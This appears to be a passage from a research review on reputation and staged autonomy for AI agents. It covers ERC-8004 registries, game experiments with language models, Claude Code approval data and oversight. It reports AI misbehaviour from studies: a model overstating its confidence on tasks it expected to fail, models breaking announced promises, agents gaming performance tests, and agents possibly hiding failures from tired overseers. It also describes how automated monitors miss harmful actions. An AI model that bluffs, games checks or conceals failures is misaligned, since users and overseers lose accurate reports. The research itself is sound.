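| Model, instructions and tools together | How well this agent does this kind of work | A change to any part |
| Operator | Honesty and care in supervising agents | New owners or managers |
| Account | Past results under that account | A sale, or a change of the agent behind it |

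ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. In an online discussion of the proposal, an AI developer pointed out that an agent's registered identity doesn't include its language model, although the model can greatly affect the agent's behaviour. An operator could therefore replace the model without telling anyone and keep all the agent's ratings.

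After an update, a shared record can rebuild confidence in an agent quickly if each result is labelled with the agent's version. A longer record for the old version doesn't make the update any safer. In the earlier example, the firm needed another 68 clean tasks after an update. One firm handling 100 invoices a month would take about three weeks to reach that number, while 100 such firms pooling their results would take about five hours.

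People can also buy a record, because each identity in ERC-8004 is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings go with it. Another participant in the discussion of *ERC-8004* objected that an agent might perform differently after the sale. In the invoice example, a thief takes about $2,000 on average before getting caught, so a good record is worth at least that much to a thief.

Selling names has one advantage, which is that a seller who can privately sell its name on leaving has a reason to behave well until then (Tadelis 2000, cited in Friedman and Resnick). An operator that could sell its name for $2,000 after its last invoice would have as much to lose as if it had posted a $2,000 bond. The advantage disappears if customers can see that the name has changed hands and discount its record.

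*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a way to link an agent's registrations on different blockchains. An agent benefits from a good record only while the link to it is active, but penalties stay with the agent's identity even after it removes the link. This stops an agent from escaping a penalty by unlinking one registration, but doesn't stop the owner from abandoning the whole identity and creating another.

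Someone can also copy an agent and claim its record. If a competitor runs the same published model with the same tools, the original's record is good evidence about the copy's error rate but no evidence about whether the competitor will divert payments. A customer therefore needs to know which version is running and who operates it, so they can judge reliability from the version's record and honesty from the operator's.

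Even a record of the right model may not apply to a new kind of work. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had models announce a move in a game and then choose what to do. In groups of identical agents, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game and broke it 62% of the time in another. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15% to 97%. Breaking a promise did not always do harm. Llama agents often announced that they would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off. A single rating for "keeping promises" would not show how much a model's behavior varied between games or whether its broken promises did harm.

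### ERC-8004, step by step

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004*, and its contracts have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how people used them up to mid-May in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* The deployed system works as follows:

1. An operator registers an agent and receives a numbered token. The token can point to a file with the agent's name, its description and the addresses of its services.
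2. A customer finds the agent, then hires and pays it outside the registry.
3. The customer posts a rating, which consists of a number and up to two tags saying what the number measures. A link to further evidence, such as proof of payment, is optional.
4. The customer can later mark the rating as withdrawn, and anyone can post a reply, but the original stays on record.
5. The next customer chooses which reviewers and tags to count, and the registry calculates the average.

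The design also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the main networks they studied.

The first draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent to authorise each customer's feedback when it accepted the task. A later draft kept this rule but warned that fake customers could still inflate ratings. The rule might also have let an operator authorise its friends and refuse likely critics. The deployed version accepts ratings from any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators, but an owner can evade this restriction by opening another account.

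When one person poses as many, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack. It is very easy here because a rating can be almost any number and the registry takes a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one further rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would help only a little. An agent with four ratings that average 80 could reach 90 with four fake ratings of 100, and the median agent needed just one. The median cost of posting a rating was between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents, depending on the blockchain.

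Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
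| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, so the method may flag some genuine reviewers. But even if every reviewer is genuine, a customer can't tell whether the reviewers ever used the agent, because evidence of transactions is missing.

Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a transaction, replacing the average with a median or similar measure, and limiting the influence of accounts with the same funder. Proof of payment would raise the cost of a fake rating, but an operator could still hire its own agent and pay itself. They also suggest making more influential ratings cost more, for example by requiring reviewers to stake money on them.

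*AgentValve* (2026) instead relies on how much trust honest participants extend to the people and agents they know. If honest firms are willing to risk a total of $500 on an operator and everyone connected to it, that total stays at $500 even if the operator creates a thousand accounts that vouch for each other. The drawback is that an honest newcomer with no connections gets no trust.

### Gossip among language-model agents

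Agents can also warn each other without a registry. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, using a game in which one agent can pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never repay the donor. In an open-ended game with no shared information, self-interested agents should never give. If recipients tell everyone what the donor did, giving can be worthwhile when

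γ ≥ c/b

where γ is the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to this one. For example, if giving costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, agents need a γ of at least one third. A known last round removes the incentive to give, even if everyone can see everything.

Zhu and colleagues ran versions of this game and others with eight language models. After each move, the agent affected by it or watching it could post a message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. All the agents could read these messages before making later choices. This gossip consistently increased cooperation, and the agents gradually stopped helping those who never gave. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the written messages, which also conveyed what the group expected.

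The models differed in how much their cooperation depended on gossip. Without it, GPT-4o Mini still gave 36% of the time in the open-ended game, although giving earned it nothing, while DeepSeek-V3.1's chat model never gave. Reasoning models followed the incentives more closely, cooperating when a reputation made it worthwhile and otherwise refusing. A shared record should therefore matter more as operators adopt reasoning models.

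The agents also coped with some false gossip by comparing it with their own experience, which a one-off customer doesn't have. The recipients in the donation game had another advantage over users of ERC-8004, because each had actually dealt with the agent it described and could see exactly what that agent had done.

### The Confidence Game

Customers rely on both an agent's past results and what it tells them about its chances of success, and an agent paid per task has a reason to exaggerate those chances. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse this problem in *The Confidence Game*.

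In each of two rounds, a user can do a task herself, which is costly but always succeeds, or pay an agent a smaller fee to try. The agent privately learns whether the task is hard or easy for it, then reports low or high confidence. In the paper's experiments, the agent has a 15% chance of succeeding on a hard task and an 85% chance on an easy one, and delegating is worthwhile for the user if the chance is above 60%. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able. An able agent finds more of its tasks easy. The user sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates.

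After the second round, the agent's reputation no longer matters to it, so a strategic agent always reports high confidence if that gets it hired. Delegating can still make sense. Suppose half of agents are honest and half of tasks are easy. Agents then report high confidence on all the easy tasks and half the hard ones, and they succeed at 62% of these tasks. If only 40% of agents were honest, the success rate would be just under 60%, and the user should do the work herself.

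Truthful reporting is also not an equilibrium in the first round. If every strategic agent told the truth, a report of high confidence would always mean an easy task, and the user would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent could then do better by claiming high confidence on a hard task, because it would collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it failed.

How often the agent bluffs depends on the state of its reputation:

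- If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future.
- If one failure would cost it the next job, it compares the two fees. Let δ be the weight on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next. A bluff gains δ and has an 85% chance of losing 1 − δ, so the agent always bluffs if δ is above 0.46. Below that it bluffs some of the time.
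- If its reputation is so weak that even a successful high report would not keep the user's trust, it always bluffs only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

These results assume that the user delegates after a high report and not after a low one. Strategic agents can also hide easy tasks by giving low reports, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority. In the first two cases, the prospect of more work restrains the agent only while its reputation is fragile. An agent with an excellent reputation can exaggerate more freely, much as the operator with a 99.9% reputation could get away with an occasional theft.

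Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model and told the model its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not come from misjudging its chances. They tried 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and δ. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed more often once δ passed 0.46, by 12 to 16 percentage points.

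Where theory predicts that the agent should always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It put the chance that the user would delegate after a high report at only 68%, when she was certain to. It also underestimated how safe its reputation was, so a model that understood its position better might have bluffed more.

In a further test, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice maths questions correctly. When asked directly, it was overconfident, with an average confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 73%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 10 to 19 percentage points. When its stated confidence was at least 90%, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% of the time inside it.

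To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues gave the model's reports from the main experiment to a simulated user and compared her results with what she would have gained from an honest agent. If she took the reports at face value, she lost 68% of the gains from delegation. About 71% of that loss came from information the reports no longer contained, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could recover only the rest, about a fifth of the original gains. If every agent was strategic and fewer than 64% were able, a user who believed the reports would have done better without an agent.

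The experiment used one model in an artificial game, so 56% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents exaggerate. The game also lasts only two rounds, which gives the user little chance to compare reports with results. A shared record could make that comparison possible. If half of tasks are hard and an agent bluffs as the model did, it will succeed at only about 60% of the tasks for which it gives a high report. Over 100 such tasks, we would expect an honest agent to succeed 85 times and this one 60, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The record would have to include what the agent claimed before each task as well as the outcome.

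### Many copies with one flaw

A shared record is particularly useful for finding rare faults common to all copies of an agent. Suppose a million copies of the invoice agent each handle ten invoices, with a failure rate of one in 100,000. Nearly every customer sees none fail, but the ten million invoices include about 100 failures, enough for someone to notice a pattern.

That works only if the failures are spread out over time. If a new tax form triggers the flaw on 1 January, every copy could fail that morning, before anyone has posted a warning. At $2,400 each, a million botched invoices would cost $2.4 billion. Ten million tasks completed without error the previous year would be no protection, because none of them included the new form. Firms can reduce this risk by using agents built on different models or by letting a few copies handle the new form first.

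Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies another way in which shared risk weakens discipline. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* is about prices, not reputations. Each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The agent chooses how much capacity to divert, b, to maximise

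m × (profit from the remaining capacity) + (score from diverting b)

where m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep after allowing for a loss that hits the whole economy.

When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so the agents have a reason to divert less. But diversion also makes the common loss more likely. If there is a 20% chance of losing half of all output, m is 0.9, so an agent values each dollar of profit at 90 cents while its score keeps its full value. An economy can therefore settle into either low diversion with high profits or high diversion with low profits.

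The price effect works only if agents place some value on their firms' profits, and the model assumes they do. To roughly estimate the likely size of these effects, Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible values. Their central answers implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion, but the exercise was exploratory and did not measure how real agents behave.

A loss shared by all operators could weaken reputations in a similar way. If the invoice operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure elsewhere will soon end demand for AI bookkeeping, its expected future profit may fall by half, whether or not it behaves well. It would then need the prospect of twice as much future work to stay honest. A single firm can't remove that risk by choosing an operator with a better reputation.

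Pinter also finds that more checking by every firm doesn't necessarily make people better off. If checking leads agents to do more useful work, wages rise and that work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the incentive to divert. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help, because it can reduce diversion and the risk of a common loss without reducing useful output.

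## Staged autonomy in practice: permission schemes and how users behave

A staged-autonomy scheme widens or narrows an agent's permissions in set steps as evidence comes in. The invoice firm's rising and falling payment limit is a small example. Researchers and Singapore's government have published more general schemes. There is also now some data on how people loosen their control over agents when they have no scheme to follow.

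### Four published schemes

Tomašev and colleagues propose a scheme they call graduated authority, in which an agent with a weak reputation must work under human oversight and strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention. Reputation is the agent's public record, whereas trust is a threshold that each principal sets for a particular task, so an agent with an excellent record could still fall short of what a hospital requires. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent with a good enough record gets standing permission. For high-stakes tasks, the agent gets access only while the task lasts, and a human may have to approve that access first.

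If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, a "circuit breaker" automatically cancels its permissions, including any it passed on to other agents. The scheme's weak point is its reliance on the agent's record. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build up a reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role:

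1. As an operator, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can watch a log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene.

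Under their proposal, an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own private tests. Promotion therefore depends on testing, and a good track record doesn't count toward it. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment can invalidate the certificate, although renewal could be quick after a minor change.

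IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that deploy agents. It adapts the levels above into four degrees of human involvement, ranging from human review of every action to audits afterwards. The guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary of the first version, explains that a rollout might begin with only certain users or features.

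IMDA also wants organisations to check their human overseers, for instance by monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. Fintech News Singapore reports that one reason is that users may over-trust systems that have been reliable in the past. This could be a problem for any scheme that gives agents more autonomy based on their past performance.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes four stages of autonomy. Assisted agents only advise, and collaborative agents share the work. Agents under supervised autonomy carry out limited tasks with human review, and agents under governed autonomy act more freely within set policies. An agent moves up by showing that it is reliable, aligned and safe. The paper gives no failure rate or number of tasks for any stage, and its example of an agent that answers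 customers' emails is only an illustration, with no evidence from real use.

| | Graduated authority | Autonomy certificates | Singapore's guidance | Three-pillar framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Capped transactions, mandatory oversight | User plans and directs | Human reviews every action | Agent only advises |
| Last step | Minimal intervention | User only observes | Audits after the fact | Free action within policies |
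| Evidence for promotion | Record of past tasks | Outside body's tests | Tests, then monitoring during rollout | Reliable work in use |
| Response to trouble | Automatic loss of permissions | No rule for misconduct in use | Failsafes for failures and odd behaviour | Escalation to a human |
| After a model update | No specific rule | Renewal, quicker if minor | Change management | No specific rule |
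| Main length it uses | Relationship length | Service life | Run length | Relationship length |

Singapore's guidance uses run length because its approval points determine how far an agent gets before a human checks it. The certificates depend on service life, regardless of how long the principal has used the agent. Graduated authority uses both the past and the expected future of the relationship, since the agent builds a reputation through past work and the prospect of future earnings gives its operator a reason to protect that reputation. But the permissions depend only on the past, so the scheme has no equivalent of the falling payment limit to protect the principal near the end of a contract.

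### How much one failure should count

None of this shows how far the invoice firm should demote an agent after a mistake. In the earlier examples, suitable agents never failed, so one botched payment was enough to show that an agent was unsuitable. Suppose instead that a suitable agent botches 0.1% of payments and an unsuitable one still botches 5%.

An unsuitable agent is then 50 times as likely to fail a task as a suitable one, so one failure multiplies the odds that the agent is unsuitable by 50. A clean task multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951, so it takes 78 clean tasks to cancel one failure.

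If the firm starts with a 10% chance of having an unsuitable agent, 50 tasks without a failure lower that chance to 0.9%. A failure on the next task raises it to 31%. Leaving the agent unsupervised would then lose the firm about $19 a task on average, so the firm should withdraw the permission at once and restore it slowly.

An agent can keep working after it loses some autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale from A0 to A4 that separates taking part in an action from carrying it out unaided. At A3 an agent acts alone within limits, at A2 it needs approval for anything consequential, and at A1 it can only recommend. The firm could move its agent from A3 to A2 and keep it on the same invoices. If a human then checks each payment properly, the agent can earn back its permission without putting much money at risk.

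Model updates are harder to handle. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of that group, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering. If an application needs weeks of rework to suit a new model, the old model's record is probably a poor guide to the new one.

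Yet a full reset after every update could keep an agent from ever gaining more autonomy. If the firm requires 100 clean tasks, handles 100 invoices a month and gets a new model every month, it will replace each model before giving it more autonomy. Letting an agent regain its permissions sooner after a minor change is a sensible compromise, provided that someone other than the operator decides which changes are minor.

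### How Claude Code users extend autonomy

Most users have no formal scheme. Anthropic's February 2026 study describes what they do instead, covering Claude Code and the company's public API, which other companies use to build on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that auto-approval rose gradually because trust built up steadily.

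That may be right, but the data fit several other explanations. Anthropic itself raises the possibility that users just take time to change their settings. Someone who wanted an independent agent from the start might take weeks to find the option. Habit could also explain the data. A user who has clicked "approve" hundreds of times may turn the prompts off because they are tiresome, without having learned anything about the agent's reliability.

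The mix of users also changes, because not everyone stays. Suppose 20% of new users always auto-approve, 80% never do, and nobody switches. If the users who auto-approve are 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of those who get there. Attrition alone could therefore produce the whole rise, even if no user came to trust the agent more.

The experienced group is unusual. Anthropic's auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They had also used later versions of the product. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blogger's summary of the study, notes that between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic's staff and interventions fell from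 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Following the same users over time would help to separate these explanations. If trust is the cause, people should turn approvals back on after a bad failure and be more careful for a while with a new model, whereas neither event should make much difference if habit is the cause. The published figures don't show how users respond to either event.

Later data suggest that the user's knowledge of the task matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. A model rated each user's expertise in the task. A typical instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert.

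Experts' sessions also ended in success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, about twice as often as novices' sessions did. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' and 4% of novices' still ended in success with such evidence. This is a reason to give longer runs to people who understand the work, but expertise in a task isn't the same as long experience with an agent. An accountant could count as an expert on her first day with Claude Code, while a programmer with 750 sessions could be a novice in a new language.

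### Auto mode and approval fatigue

Asking for approval before every action may be a less cautious first stage than it looks, because users accept almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But Anthropic describes a problem it calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

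Many users had already bypassed the prompts. Although they were nominally at an early stage of autonomy, with a human approving each step, they had in practice skipped to the last stage. By June 2026, 48% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any or almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with an automated check:

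1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which are easy to review and undo.
2. For other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, a second AI model judges whether the user authorised them. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
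3. The check makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then looks more carefully at whatever it flagged.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the human.

Anthropic compared auto mode with human review by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replacing one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

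In the earlier deletion example, an approver who caught 80% of mistakes saved $80 per approval. One who catches 13.6% saves $13.60, and one who catches 5% saves $5, which is less than the $10 the approver's time might cost.

The testers may have been less careful than people would be at work, since they were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. Testers who went through 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start, unless the position of the dangerous prompt was random. The decline happened within a single session, so it is evidence about long runs with many approvals, but it doesn't show that people get worse over months of use.

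Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

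In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses examined, the check flagged the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is an improvement for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

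All of these tests come from the company that sells the product. Willison, an independent commentator, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode would have failed to stop 11% of the dangerous commands.

People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and leave more room for disagreement, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that a principal could oversee an agent better by making a few substantial decisions than by making hundreds of small ones.

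Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Future figures on how many sessions run without manual approval will therefore be a poor measure of trust, because users who keep the default now get an agent that rarely asks for approval.

### Firms that became more cautious

In surveys, the technology news site VentureBeat asked firms whether they let agents make any changes to live systems based on automated tests, with no human review, or were building towards it within a year. Among firms that use autonomous agents, the share answering yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

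The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked at firms with no autonomous agents. The July survey had 108, according to Renascence. Chance would rarely produce a 19-point fall between two random samples of that size. But these were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the result doesn't show that any particular firm changed its mind.

The August group also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, 53% compared with 44%. That can't explain the fall, because the share of these people answering yes dropped even further, from 88% to 61%.

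July looks like a high point when compared with an earlier survey. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of 157 enterprises answered yes in June. That figure may include firms that don't use agents. If it does, the comparable August figure is 47%, and the fall since June is about 19 points instead of 10.

Bad experiences could be part of the reason. In August, 61% of respondents whose firms test agents before release said at least one agent had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. If such failures did make firms more cautious, a staged scheme would be working as it should, with firms using evidence to narrow permissions as well as widen them. But Plumb notes that the data don't establish a cause.

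These firms' behavior is consistent with that of Claude Code users who manually approve fewer actions over time. A programmer who turns off approvals is often working on files that are easy to restore, whereas a change to a live system can reach customers before anyone notices a mistake.

### Does long use make people better judges?

Extending trust in steps makes sense only if people can judge the agent's work at each step. Long use should help, since they learn where the agent tends to go wrong. But they also need to stay alert and keep up the skills they need to recognise a mistake.

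Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing agents wears down people's ability to oversee them. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the idea that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. Oversight is harder still because agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

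They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect could also hide its failures there.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no experiment, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Both points are plausible, but a study that followed the same overseers for a year would be more convincing.

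*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, found that participants checked more when they thought the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or confident in the AI, so checking less was often a sensible choice. But some reduced their oversight without noticing at the time, and one said their own coding skills were getting rusty.

A more hopeful reading of the Claude Code data is that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. That would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rise together. Interruptions would rise somewhat with auto-approval anyway, because users who approve each action can refuse it and have little need to interrupt. If auto-approving users interrupted on 21% of turns and everyone else on 1%, doubling the share of auto-approvers from 20% to 40% would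 raise the average from 5% to 9% even if no one became more vigilant. A gap that wide between the two groups seems unlikely, so experienced users probably are stepping in more often.

The change is still modest. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, even experienced users leave 91% of turns alone. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Monitoring can work well when mistakes are easy to undo, but nobody watching the PocketOS agent could have reacted within nine seconds.

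Monitoring also depends on what the system lets a person do. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) describe a reduced-supervision paradox, in which an agent is more useful when people watch it less, but they then rely more on the software around it to record, stop and repair its actions. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37 documents. Only 6 made clear where a person could step in, and 2 explained how to recover from a bad action.

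Shi and DiFranzo's audit suggests that someone who moves from approving to monitoring may have a detailed log of a mistake but no way to stop it, though those documents may omit controls that exist. They had no data on users, so the audit doesn't show that long use weakens users' judgement.

Poor oversight also makes a clean record weaker evidence that the agent is suitable. If the invoice firm's reviewers noticed only 13.6% of botched payments, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, 100 apparently clean tasks would lower the chance that the agent is unsuitable from 10% to 5.3%, instead of the 0.07% calculated earlier. A scheme that counts apparently clean tasks would promote the agent in both cases.

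A firm can test whether an overseer catches mistakes by planting known errors in the agent's output, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice at doing the work without AI.
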